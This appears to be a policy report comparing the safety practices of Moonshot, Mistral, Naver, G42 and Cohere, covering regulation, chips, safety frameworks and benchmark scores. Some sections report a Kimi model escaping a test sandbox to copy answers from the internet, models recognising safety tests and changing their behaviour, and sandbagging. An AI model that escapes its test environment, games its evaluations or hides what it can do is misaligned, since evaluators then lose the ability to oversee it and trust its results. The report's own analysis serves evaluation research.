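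Removing training data should be a more lasting safeguard than training a model to refuse, because the model still lacks the missing skills after someone strips out its refusals. But someone with enough computing power and suitable tasks could train those skills back in, as Z.ai's rapid improvement of GLM-5.2 suggests. Removing the data also makes the model slightly less useful to defenders, who Moonshot argues will use it to check old software that rarely gets a security review.

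Moonshot probably didn't make the change in response to a new Chinese rule. AsiaOne reports that a week before the launch, China proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malware and restricting tools that use AI to find vulnerabilities, but Moonshot must have changed its training data well before then. The government tests in July, Z.ai's announcement in August and the publicity about K3's behaviour in a test that same month are more likely to have influenced it, though the company may simply have been alarmed by its own scores.

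### K3 leaves a test environment

In early August, the American firm Frontier Security reported that K3 had escaped from a hacking test environment that UK AISI had developed. Testers normally isolate a model so that it has to solve the problems itself, but K3 reached the internet and copied the answers. Frontier Security argued that the model lacked sufficient internal controls. UK AISI replied that the test environment had been set up wrongly, according to *Kimi K3“越狱”，跑到GitHub“抄答案”！是失控还是测试有漏洞？* (2026), an article in the Chinese newspaper 每日经济新闻. Moonshot declined to comment to the newspaper.

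Both explanations can be true, since a properly isolated environment would have contained K3, but a model that kept to the purpose of the test wouldn't have used the gap. Moonshot had warned at launch that K3 could take too much initiative, and this looks like an example. K3 attacked nobody. *China AI model evaded testing, raising security concerns* (The Straits Times, 2026) mentions similar incidents involving models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, so the behaviour isn't limited to Moonshot or to labs with small budgets.

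The incident also matters for testing, because a model that copies answers gets credit for skills it hasn't shown. Testers therefore have to read records of what the model did as well as its scores. Reading these records takes skilled people much longer than running an automated test.

### Evaluation awareness

A model can also distort a test without leaving it, by recognising that it is being tested. Neo Research, a small Singapore safety lab, published a study of this in June 2026. Its founders, Clement Neo and Miro Pluckebaum, used a well-known Anthropic test that puts a model in a fictional situation where someone threatens its goals or plans to shut it down. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models had gone from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly American levels within a few months.

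The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* reports Neo Research's figures, which are more useful alongside results from two other tests.

| Test | Model | Rate of evaluation awareness |
|---|---|---|
| Neo Research, threats to the model | Claude 4.5 Opus | nearly 80% |
| | Kimi K2.6 | 60% |
| | GLM 5.1 | 39% |
| | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 17% |
| LatchBio, references to how the test was set up | Kimi K3 | about 61% |
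| | Claude Sonnet 5 | 28% |
| Concordia AI, shutdown test without guardrails | DeepSeek V4 Pro, August version | 80% |

LatchBio's *Surfacing Benchmark-Maxxing in Kimi-K3* covers 2,544 runs of K3, in which the model often tried to work out what a grader wanted, even when there was no grader. A Claude model had the highest rate in Neo Research's test, but in LatchBio's, K3's rate was more than double that of a newer Claude model. DeepSeek V4 Pro had a rate of 17 per cent in one test and 80 per cent in another, although the versions differed. The rate evidently depends a good deal on the test, so Kimi K2.6's 60 per cent isn't a fixed property of the model.

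The two news reports disagree about what the 60 per cent means. According to The Next Web, Kimi recognised the test and changed its behaviour. Chow writes only that awareness could let a model change its behaviour. This is the safer reading, since a model can notice a test without acting differently. Neo Research attributed DeepSeek's low score to weaker reasoning, so a low score doesn't necessarily indicate honesty.

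An invented example shows how large the distortion could be. Suppose a model misbehaves in 20 per cent of runs when it takes the situation for real, but in only 2 per cent when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in 60 per cent of runs, the tester will see misbehaviour in

0.6 × 2% + 0.4 × 20% = 9.2% of runs,

which is less than half the rate in real use. The tester can discard the runs in which the model mentions a test, but would then need 250 runs to keep 100. The model may also have noticed the test in some of the remaining runs without writing it down.

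Cheap tests of behaviour are probably weakened most. The cheapest reuse published scenarios of a few paragraphs, with an invented company and an obvious temptation. The model's training data may have covered these scenarios, and even if it didn't, their lack of detail reveals that they are tests. A more convincing test needs realistic files, working software and a long, ordinary task in which the temptation comes up naturally. People have to build all of this and replace it when it becomes familiar.

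Another remedy is to alter the model's internal activity while it runs. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Hua and colleagues, who used this method to make a model behave more as it would in normal use. This requires specialist staff and access to the weights. Outside researchers can't do this with closed models, but Kimi models' weights are public, so they could do it even if Moonshot doesn't. Money doesn't reliably solve the problem, however. The same paper describes an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model so often mentioned being tested.

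Tests of ability are less vulnerable in one respect, because a model can't fake solving a problem that is beyond it. As O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* explains, it can only hide what it can do, which researchers call sandbagging. K3's completed attack on the simulated network is therefore solid evidence that it has the skill, whether or not it detected that the network was fake. A clean result on a short test for blackmail is much weaker evidence of good behaviour.

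This makes it less likely that trailing labs can do safety work cheaply by copying the leaders' tests. Published tests are free, but they become less informative as more models learn to recognise them. The same applies to well-known jailbreaks. Kimi K2.6 resisted a three-year-old jailbreak that worked on DeepSeek V4 Pro, but this is weak evidence that it would resist newer ones.

### Chips and the November rule

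By renting computing power in data centres abroad, Chinese labs have been able to use advanced Nvidia chips without importing them. Since 19 November 2026, an American rule has required licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* (2026). The rule's effect will depend on how many licences the government grants.

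Unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) say Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely. This is a worst-case forecast, and a company hoping for looser rules has some reason to overstate the harm from restrictions. Constantin reports that the White House had already accused Moonshot in July of using banned Nvidia chips.

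Moonshot also faces accusations of distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. Forkast reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused it of secretly distilling Anthropic's Fable model on a large scale, and that Moonshot didn't respond to questions. In September three American security agencies named Moonshot among six Chinese companies engaged in "industrial-scale" distillation, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...* (2026).

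Chinese officials have reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (2026) notes that it is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using it to build competitors. An unnamed American official told Reuters that distillation was the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. These statements do not establish whether Moonshot broke Anthropic's terms.

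Through distillation, a lab can give its model skills learned from another model's answers without running the tests that the original developer ran. But its model may also miss skills that the original model's safeguards block. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain K3's weak hacking scores. This is plausible because a model trained on Claude's answers would get few examples of working attacks if Claude refuses to write them. K3.1 Pro's much higher score three months later shows that any such protection was short-lived.

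The accusations also give Moonshot a reason to say little about its training. NVIDIA's model card for K3 lists the training data and how Moonshot collected it as undisclosed. Outsiders need that information to judge whether a model saw a safety test during training. Commercial secrecy alone could also explain the omission, and Moonshot may have no more to hide than its competitors do.

### What scarcity does to safety work

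Fewer releases would leave more time to test each one. Four weeks of testing is about 15 per cent of a six-month release cycle but only 8 per cent of a one-year cycle. Researchers waiting for chips could spend the time building realistic tests, which takes far more human work than computing power.

They could also spend the spare time getting more out of their existing chips. Moonshot estimates that design and training changes made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient as K2 at turning computing power into capability. Such research becomes more valuable when chips are scarce, so it may take up the spare time. Longer gaps between releases also leave a lab further behind before each launch. By Raschka's method, K3.1 Pro's lag of 64 days at release would grow to 429 after a year without a better Kimi model. Moonshot would then be under great pressure to release the next one as soon as it was ready.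 However, Emery-Xu and colleagues' model suggests that rivals who are far apart compete less.

Running tests takes little computing power, so scarce chips aren't a good reason to skip them. At Moonshot's prices, all ten attempts at the simulated network attack would cost about $860, assuming 88 per cent of the tokens are input the model has recently processed, 10 per cent are new input and 2 per cent are output.

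Changing the model in response to a test can take much more computing power than running the test. To remove the security data from K3.1 Pro, Moonshot had to repeat some of its training or run a comparison version alongside it, using chips it could have used for the next model. Filters also use computing power on every request, which leaves less for paying customers. Chip limits are therefore more likely to discourage repairs and safeguards than to discourage tests. But scarcity doesn't rule out compute-intensive safety work, since Moonshot did some in October, when chips were already hard to get.

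K3's size also makes it hard for outsiders to run. Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators, the specialised chips used for AI. This keeps most criminals from running the full model themselves, but it makes independent testing harder. The way K3 was hosted limited UK AISI and CAISI to a selection of their cyber tests.

Moonshot could help settle the question by publishing when it finishes training each model, how long it tests the model afterward and how much chip time goes to safety. If the time between major models doubles but testing time stays the same, the company will have spent the extra months on capability. If it stops making comparisons like the one for K3.1 Pro and gives a lack of chips as the reason, scarcity will have done harm. More safety results after November wouldn't be enough to show that the slower pace was responsible, because Z.ai and Moonshot had both started to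 publish more before the rule took effect. It would be better to compare labs that lose access to foreign chips with similar labs that keep it.

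## Mistral: a low grade under the strictest law

Mistral, the best-known European developer of general-purpose models, is subject to the European Union's AI Act, which sets more detailed safety duties for such models than American or Chinese law does. It has also signed the Code of Practice on how to meet those duties. Yet it came last of nine developers in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which outside experts graded each company's safety practices. Mistral scored 0.33 out of 4.3, behind DeepSeek at 0.47 and xAI at 0.65.

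The index covers evidence up to 3 June 2026. By then Mistral had published no safety framework, although it had promised one when it signed the Seoul commitments in 2024. The index found nothing published by Mistral about testing whether its flagship, Mistral Large 3, could help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, and the company didn't answer the institute's survey. In October Mistral released a stronger model, Large 4, and described some of its safety testing. There was still no public sign of a framework in early December.

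### What the AI Act requires

The Act bases a developer's duties on how many arithmetic operations it takes to train a model. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the two thresholds. Above 10²³ operations, a developer must document its model and follow EU copyright law. Above 10²⁵, the Act presumes that the model poses "systemic risk", and the developer must also make sure it is safe and secure.

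Open-weight models under a free licence are exempt from some of the paperwork at the lower threshold. This exemption ends at the upper threshold of 10²⁵, so Mistral can't avoid the safety duties by giving its models away. Once a model crosses the upper threshold, the developer has two weeks to notify the European Commission. The developer may argue that the model poses no systemic risk despite its size, and the Commission may impose the duties on a smaller model that it considers risky enough.

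The Act leaves most of the detail to the Code. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign has to show in some other way that it meets the same duties. Mistral signed, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined, according to the encyclopedia entry *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

The Code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) applies only to models with systemic risk. According to *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, every developer of such a model must manage four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

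| Duty | When | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Two weeks before the model goes on the market | The Commission's AI Office; sometimes a public summary |
| Model report, with test results and safeguards | By the time the model goes on the market, or up to 15 working days later if the AI Office accepts an interim report | The AI Office; sometimes a public summary |
| Reports of serious incidents | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | The AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities |
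| Protection of the weights against theft | Until the developer publishes or deletes them | The AI Office, through the framework and model report |

The public gets much less information than the AI Office. Developers must publish summaries only as far as this helps to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they can remove trade secrets and details that would help attackers. They don't need to publish a summary for a model that is at least as safe as one that has already gone through the full process. A company could therefore meet all its duties under the Code and still appear to outsiders to have no framework.

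The Code also regulates safety spending, though it sets no amount. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that a developer must name the people who oversee, own, monitor and check its risks, and give them enough staff, money, information and computing power to do so.

The allowances for small firms mostly reduce paperwork. A small firm may comply in simpler ways, skip some of the reporting and ask the AI Office for help with outside evaluation, but it still has to test for the four risks. The allowances cover firms with fewer than 250 staff and also "small mid-caps", which have fewer than 750 staff and either a turnover of at most €150 million or a balance sheet of at most €129 million. Mistral raised €1.7 billion in September 2025, which puts its balance sheet far over the limit, so its status depends on its headcount and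 turnover, both of which have grown quickly.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission couldn't enforce them for the first year. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (Martino Lena, 2026) lists the powers the Commission has had since 2 August 2026. Through the AI Office, it can demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures. It can also fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

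Corrective measures can include withdrawing a model from the market, which works for a model behind an API but does little about weights that people have already downloaded. Mistral presents this as an advantage. Nolan (2026), in *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*, quotes its vice president of science, Pierre Stock, as saying that once weights are public "it's impossible to cut off access". Stock was referring to the American order that forced Anthropic to suspend two models for nearly three weeks in June. But a European regulator that found a serious danger in Large 4 would face the same obstacle, so it would have only the time between the model report and the release of the weights to act.

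### Which models cross the threshold

Large 4 probably does. Training takes roughly

6 × active parameters × tokens

arithmetic operations, where active parameters are the ones the model uses for any one token. Large 4 has 1 trillion parameters but only 49 billion active ones, according to Mistral, so it would reach 10²⁵ operations after about 34 trillion tokens. That is a lot of text, but Alibaba reported using 36 trillion tokens for its Qwen3 models in 2025.

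The hardware allows a second estimate. Mistral trained Large 4 on 3,800 Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips. Each can do about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at 16-bit precision, and a typical training run achieves perhaps 35 per cent of that. At that rate the cluster would reach the threshold in 35 days, and a flagship model usually trains for longer.

It is harder to tell whether Large 3 reached the threshold of 10²⁵ operations. Mistral's model card says its language model has 39 billion active parameters, so it would have needed 43 trillion tokens to get there. That would have taken close to four months on its 3,000 older H200 chips. Large 2, from July 2024, used all of its 123 billion parameters for every token, and Epoch AI put its training at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. Large 2 is among the models with a 2027 deadline.

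A better model can therefore fall below the threshold even though its weaker predecessor was above it, because efficient design lowers the count. This benefits a lab with little computing power. The Commission's right to add smaller models is meant to close this gap, but it works only if officials notice what those models can do.

### Outside tests of Mistral's models

The Future of Life Institute's index includes safety benchmarks run by other organisations, and a bad result on those can't be explained by a missing document. On TrustLLM, which combines tests of truthfulness, safety, fairness, privacy, ethics and robustness, Large 3 scored 0.50, while the other seven models with results scored between 0.57 and 0.62. Large 3 came second on truthfulness but clearly last on safety, privacy and robustness.

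Large 3 also came last on a set of six tests from the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, with an average of 69.3, where lower is better. DeepSeek V4 Pro had the next-worst average, 60.2, and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 had the best, 34.8. Large 3 lied in 58.6 per cent of cases when pressured to do so. Large 3 and DeepSeek's model refused none of the virology questions that experts considered too hazardous to answer, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro refused only 0.5 per cent, but Opus 4.7 refused about 58 per cent and xAI's Grok 4.3 about 56 per cent. In text-based adventure games, Large 3 did less gratuitous harm than the Anthropic and OpenAI models.

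Mistral Large 3 dates from December 2025, and the index mostly compared it with models from 2026. Its age and weaker general ability may explain some of its deficit, but the safety gap is wide, and Mistral had no newer model at that level.

Older results are mixed. Enkrypt AI's *Multimodal Red Teaming Report* (2025) found that two of Mistral's Pixtral models, which handle images as well as text, were 60 times as likely as GPT-4o and a Claude model to produce content about the sexual exploitation of children. They were 40 times as likely to produce content about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Enkrypt sells AI security products, and a ratio can become huge when the comparison models almost never fail, so it is hard to tell from these figures how often the Pixtral models failed. By contrast, MLCommons' *Mistral Large 24.11 with output moderation (Recipe)* reports a French-language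 test in which a late version of Large 2, with a filter on its answers, earned "Very Good", the second-highest of five grades.

The filter matters because Mistral gives away many of its best models. It published the weights of Large 3 and Large 4, and those of Medium 3.5 under a modified MIT licence, as ConductAtlas notes, but it had kept the earlier Medium 3 for paying API customers. Anyone who runs the open models has to add a filter themselves. Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* describes a free one, a 3-billion-parameter model that checks text and images for unsafe content. It needs about 6 per cent as much computing per token as Large 4, so an honest company can run it with little extra computing.

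### The preview of Large 4

Mistral launched a public preview of Large 4 on 6 October and published the weights 23 days later, on 29 October. In between, cybersecurity companies, vetted partners and state authorities tested a version with reduced moderation and stronger cyber capabilities. Giving testers a less restricted model is good practice. The wait was also longer than Z.ai's 14 days for GLM-5.3 or Moonshot's 12 for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

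But Mistral kept training the model during the preview. Three more weeks of reinforcement learning raised its score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, from 28 to 41 per cent. The testers who started in early October tested a noticeably weaker model than the one the public received. Mistral had also announced at the start that it would release the weights by the end of the month, so the testing had to fit that deadline.

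Mistral reports that the final version of Large 4 refused 96.6 per cent of malicious cyber requests, the highest rate among the open models it compared. Kimi K3 refused 94 per cent, GLM-5.3 87 per cent and DeepSeek V4 Pro 51 per cent. The requests, drawn from three public test sets, state or imply a harmful purpose. But when others tested two of these models, GLM-5.3 refused none of Irregular's 13 simulated attacks, and K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting anything in the British and American government tests. Large 4 may do better in tests like these, but its refusal rate isn't evidence that it would.

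Mistral treats refusals mainly as a problem for defenders. In one test, a model has to reproduce a real flaw in open-source software and then patch it. The preview scored 82 per cent, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored near zero because they refused the task. As with GLM-5.2, a model that complies with such requests is also useful to attackers.

Stock told Nolan that Large 4 was the best open-weight model on cyber, but Mistral's own chart of the Artificial Analysis Cyber Index, which covers finding, reproducing and patching flaws, shows Large 4 at 51 per cent, behind DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 57 and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro at 56. Large 4's lower score counts in Mistral's favour on marginal risk, because people could already download a model at least as capable on this measure. The index doesn't cover building a working attack, the skill that had led Z.ai to delay GLM-5.3.

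### Too little money

Mistral has little money by frontier standards. Stock describes its 10-megawatt cluster as "a fraction of what all the competitors use". A lack of money could explain why it doesn't run expensive biology tests, which need specialists and laboratories.

It can't explain the missing framework. METR (2025), a nonprofit evaluator, has published a sample framework based on the Code and on California's AI safety law, and a company could adapt it in a few weeks. Mistral could also afford a modest test programme. If a Grace Blackwell chip costs $3 an hour, the whole cluster costs about $274,000 a day, and the three extra weeks of training cost at most $5.7 million, roughly the same as a year of the hypothetical 15-person test programme. Mistral paid for the training because a higher coding score would help sell the model.

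### Disagreement about the risk

The Future of Life Institute judged Mistral the most dismissive of frontier risk among the nine companies. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, told *The New York Times* in 2024, "The whole A.G.I. rhetoric is about creating God", and added that he believed in neither God nor A.G.I. If Mistral considers loss of control a quasi-religious idea, it has little reason to pay people to test for it.

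Mistral took the same position in its lobbying. In 2023 Cédric O, a former French digital minister who advised the company and held shares in it, warned that the AI Act could kill Mistral. Mensch argued that the law should regulate products that use AI rather than the underlying models, because product makers would then demand safe models from their suppliers. That November, France, Germany and Italy proposed that model developers regulate themselves. The final Act kept binding duties but left much of the detail to the Code.

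Mensch's argument holds for harm to customers, such as a model leaking a bank's data, but not for a stranger who downloads the weights to attack someone else, because that person can use the model without going through a product maker.

In July 2025 Mensch joined dozens of European executives in asking the EU to delay parts of the Act for two years. Despite his objections, Mistral signed the Code within weeks. It probably had a commercial reason to comply, since it sells "sovereign" European AI to banks and governments.

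Disagreement also fits what Mistral publishes. It reports on refusals, cyber defence and filters, which matter to customers, and it brought in outside testers for cyber. It has published least about loss of control and weapons, which customers seldom ask about. Its views may be partly self-interested, since a lab that trails the leaders and gives away its model weights would lose more than most from strict rules, but that wouldn't change their effect on its safety work.

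### Compliance out of public view

Mistral may have filed a full framework in Brussels. The Code would allow it to keep most of it private, and the index, which relied on public evidence, would still have given Mistral an F. OpenAI publicly set out its compliance in July, just before enforcement began (Daws, 2026, *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code*), but it has published frameworks since 2023 and could reuse them.

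According to the index, hackers stole 450 repositories of Mistral's source code and training data in May 2026 and threatened to leak them unless someone bought them. Mistral confirmed a breach but said its core systems and user data were unaffected. The Code gives a developer five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving a model with systemic risk. The public can't tell whether this breach met that standard or whether Mistral reported it.

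Private compliance would explain the missing framework and perhaps the missing test results, but not Large 3's poor scores on outside benchmarks. It also wouldn't explain why Mistral ignored a survey that Z.ai answered, even though Z.ai faces no comparable law. Disagreement about the risk explains both better than a shortage of money does, although Large 3's scores may partly reflect weaker training.

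Mistral most likely gives the AI Office what the law demands and publishes what helps sell its models. That would match the prediction that labs do what a rule requires and little else. If Large 4 did cross 10²⁵ operations, Mistral should have had a framework ready two weeks before the October preview, because offering a model through an API counts as putting it on the market. In that case, unless the Commission has accepted that Large 4 poses no systemic risk, Mistral either has a framework it hasn't published or has broken the Code it signed.

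## Cohere, Naver, G42 and other small labs that published frameworks

Mistral is one of 16 companies that promised at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024 to publish a safety framework, and four more signed later. Cohere, Naver and G42 kept the promise, so their frameworks show what developers well behind the frontier are willing to put in writing.

### The promise made in Seoul

The signatories agreed to publish "a safety framework focused on severe risks" by the next summit, held in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) required each company to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless the company reduced it, explain how it chose them, and give specific examples. Each company also had to say what it would do when a model reached a threshold, and in the extreme case it promised not to develop or deploy the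 model at all.

The companies also promised to let outsiders test their models by attacking them, to protect unreleased weights and to provide enough resources to carry out the framework. They would report publicly on how they were keeping these promises and explain any change in their approach, but could withhold details of their progress that would increase risk or reveal sensitive business information out of proportion to the benefit. The promises are voluntary, so a company that breaks them risks only embarrassment.

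The commitments apply only to "frontier" models, which the text defines as models that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced ones. Under a literal reading, a lab six months behind has committed to publishing a framework but has no model to apply it to. Few second-tier labs could comfortably make this argument, since they advertise their models as nearly equal to the best.

### Who published

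By December 2025, 12 of the 20 signatories had published a framework, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. These included eight of the nine large American signatories. The ninth, IBM, had only summarised its existing AI governance practices.

Of the other 11 signatories, only Cohere, Naver, G42 and the American start-up Magic had published a frontier safety framework. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six that had not: Mistral, Z.ai (under its old name, Zhipu), MiniMax, 01.AI, Inflection AI and Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute. Samsung, the remaining signatory, had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. Some of the six had less to apply a framework to. Microsoft, for example, had hired most of Inflection's staff two months before the summit.

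Location explains part of this pattern. None of the three Chinese signatories had published a framework, but in Abu Dhabi one company had and one institute had not.

### Naver's two frameworks

Naver, which runs South Korea's main search engine, published its framework 27 days after the summit. NAVER's *AI Safety Framework (ASF)* (2024) covers two risks. One is loss of control, which Naver defines as AI systems causing "severe disempowerment of the human species". The other is misuse, such as developing biochemical weapons.

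For loss of control, Naver set itself the goal of evaluating its most capable systems every three months, or sooner if their performance had increased sixfold. It suggested using the amount of computing as an indicator of performance. For misuse, it used a grid based on a system's purpose and its need for safety guardrails:

| | Low need for guardrails | High need for guardrails |
|---|---|---|
| General purpose | Deploy and monitor | Withhold until safety measures are in place |
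| Special purpose | Authorised users only | Do not deploy |

The bottom right cell is the kind of rule called for in the Seoul text, but Naver didn't say which test results would put a system there, and it named no test for loss of control or for help with weapons. It tested its HyperCLOVA X models on data sets built around Korean culture and society, which deal largely with social bias and sensitive questions. These are reasonable things for a Korean search company to test, but they have little bearing on the two risks in the framework.

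Naver replaced this framework on 7 July 2026. NAVER's *AI Safety Framework 2.0* (2026) assesses individual services, such as a shopping agent, which may combine Naver's models with other companies'. It aims to protect users, the wider public and the businesses around the service from physical harm, economic loss and unjust discrimination.

Loss of control is no longer a category, and neither are weapons, though physical safety could cover them. The quarterly evaluations and the rule against deployment are also gone. A service in the highest risk class needs an impact assessment before launch and further evaluation afterwards. Naver uses its safety evaluations to decide whether a service meets its standards, so it could still refuse to launch one, but it doesn't publish the standards.

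The new version of Naver's framework is better in two respects. It makes the AI Safety Center, which Naver has had since March 2026, responsible for AI safety across the company, with the board of directors above it. Lee reports in *Naver Overhauls AI Safety Framework… Expands Scrutiny to Include Users and Services* (2026) that Naver also applied its new review process to the AI Tab, a product launched in June.

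Naver says it rewrote its framework because of its move into services, its use of several models at once and changes in the law. These are good reasons to add service-level checks, but they don't explain why Naver removed the model-level ones, since an agent that shops for millions of people still depends on its underlying model.

### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's AI Basic Act has been in force since 22 January 2026. It regulates "high-impact" AI in fields such as health care and lending, and requires companies to tell users when they are dealing with generative AI. Developers of very large models must also identify, assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life, and set up a system to monitor and respond to safety incidents.

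The safety rule covers models trained with at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, ten times the European Union's threshold. By the formula used for Mistral's models, a model with 100 billion active parameters would reach that threshold only after training on 167 trillion tokens, more than four times what Alibaba used for Qwen3. Mistral's cluster of 3,800 chips would need nearly a year to do that much training. Naver is therefore very unlikely to have trained a model that the rule covers, and the same is probably true of other Korean developers, such as LG, SK Telecom and Upstage. The Act also applies to foreign companies with Korean users, so the safety rule is more likely to bind the leading American developers.

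The Act as passed caps fines at 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and the government said it would impose none for at least the first year.

Naver's new framework follows the parts of the Act that apply to the company. Its top risk class is based on the Act's definition of high-impact AI, and one section covers telling users about generative AI. The loss-of-control evaluations that Naver dropped correspond most closely to the part of the Act that doesn't apply to the company. This fits the prediction that labs do little beyond what a rule requires, although Naver's change of business strategy could also explain it.

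### G42's levels

G42 (2025) announced its framework on 6 February 2025, four days before the Paris summit. G42 had help from METR and from SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies how companies manage AI risks. The framework sets capability thresholds for two risks, biological weapons and automated cyberattacks. G42 lists autonomous operation and advanced manipulation as possible later additions.

When a model reaches a threshold, G42 is supposed to move it up one or both of two four-level scales. The deployment scale rises from basic safeguards to real-time monitoring and filters, then to phased release and adversarial testing, and finally to "maximum safety protocols". The security scale sets increasing protections against theft of the weights, and only its first level allows an open-source release. This is a simple way to connect a test result to a decision about releasing weights, provided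 G42 runs the test first.

G42's Frontier AI Governance Board oversees the system and has four senior staff, including the chief responsible AI officer and the general counsel. G42 also promised yearly external audits and transparency reports. It planned to phase all this in over more than a year, starting with the governance structures and basic security.

### Cohere's rule against getting worse

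Cohere sells models to businesses, often for use on the customer's own servers. *The Cohere Secure AI Frontier Model Framework* (Cohere, 2025) focuses on the risks these customers face. For example, Cohere rates both the likelihood and the severity of a model summarising job applications in a discriminatory way as high. It rates malware as potentially very severe but unlikely, because employers usually control how staff use their tools.

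Before a launch, Cohere runs benchmarks, such as one for social bias, and hires outsiders to try to break into the software packages that contain its models. The chief scientist makes the final decision. Cohere considers a model acceptable if the tests show "no significant regressions" from earlier versions, a standard it calls its bright line.

The rule is cheap and easy to follow, but one weakness is that small losses can add up. Suppose Cohere treated a fall of two percentage points in refusals of harmful requests as insignificant. A model that refused 95 per cent could lose two points in each of ten releases and end at 75 per cent without breaking the rule. Cohere could fix this at almost no cost by comparing each model with the best earlier version rather than the previous one.

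The second weakness is harder to fix. The rule tests for regressions, but a dangerous capability is usually an improvement in performance, so the rule misses it. GLM-5.3 more than doubled its predecessor's score at building attacks, which a regression test would have counted as an improvement.

| | Cohere, 2025 | Naver, 2024 | Naver, 2026 | G42, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risks | Harmful outputs, malicious use, security breaches | Loss of control, misuse | Physical, economic and discriminatory harm from services | Biological weapons, cyberattacks |
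| Threshold | No significant regression | Need for guardrails, with no test score | Expected impact, type of service and breadth of use | Dangerous capability in either area |
| Tests promised | Benchmarks, red-teaming, break-in tests | Every three months or at a sixfold increase | Before and after launch | Throughout a model's life |
| At the threshold | Fix before launch | Restrict, delay or don't deploy | Impact assessment or tailored safeguards | Stricter deployment and security levels |
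| Who decides | Chief scientist | Board of directors | Board of directors | Governance board of senior staff |
| Named application | None | HyperCLOVA X, for Korean social data sets | AI Tab | None in its public summary |

Naver is the only one of the three known to have revised its framework. In December 2025, METR's list included update dates only for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI.

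Magic made its full programme of dangerous-capability evaluations conditional on a score of 50 per cent on LiveCodeBench, a public coding test, so that it could put off the expensive tests until its models were capable enough to need them. METR's free template, *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, applies the same principle. It lets a developer skip the expensive tests if its model is behind the frontier of early 2024, scores low on cheap tests of hazardous skills and has had no special training on chemical or biological data. This suits a lab that is years behind the frontier, but not one that is only months behind, such as Z.ai.

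### Cohere's case for present risks

Cohere deliberately left catastrophic risks out of its framework. It argues that research on them is immature and often doesn't clearly explain how the harm would happen. It says that studies of biological risk look at access to information but ignore the other steps needed to make a weapon, and that they don't systematically compare models with other sources, such as the internet. Cohere therefore prefers to focus on risks that are "known, measurable, or observable today".

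This was a serious argument in February 2025. Producing a pathogen is much harder than reading about one, and a company with a small safety team has to choose which risks to work on. Discrimination in hiring is common and can keep someone from getting a job. Cohere's customers can also notice it and complain, so the company is more likely to learn whether its work on the problem is effective. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) gave Cohere the best mark of any company for how it prioritizes risks by likelihood and severity.

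The main objection is that some harms can't be undone. Stelling and colleagues, who all worked at SaferAI, point out that aviation and nuclear power improved their safety practices by learning from accidents. A company can correct a biased hiring tool after the first complaints, but an attack with a biological weapon might leave no chance to learn. Waiting until such a risk is observable may mean waiting until the harm has happened. Weak evidence is a reason to run better tests, and Cohere itself calls for more work on methods.

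Cohere's standard is also outdated for cyberattacks. By mid-2026, government testers had watched Kimi K3 complete a simulated attack on a company network, so this risk is now measurable and, by Cohere's own rule, belongs in its framework. Biology remains less certain, though Concordia found that DeepSeek's V4 Pro may help users fix failed laboratory work, which is one of the steps Cohere said researchers had ignored.

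Cohere rates malicious use as unlikely because employers supervise their staff, but it has published the weights of some models, including Command A, for non-commercial use, and nobody supervises the people who download them. Cohere also can't see how customers use models they run privately, so it relies on those customers to monitor use themselves.

Cohere promised at the AI Seoul Summit to say when a severe risk would become intolerable, but it did not do so.

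### How the frameworks scored

Stelling and colleagues scored all 12 published frameworks on 65 criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. One criterion is whether a company states the maximum risk it will accept. Each framework received between 0 and 100 per cent on each criterion, depending on how fully it addressed it. Firm promises scored higher than phrases such as "may consider". The overall score is the average of the scores for four areas, each a weighted average of its own criteria.

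| | Identifying risks | Analysing risks | Reducing risks | Governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
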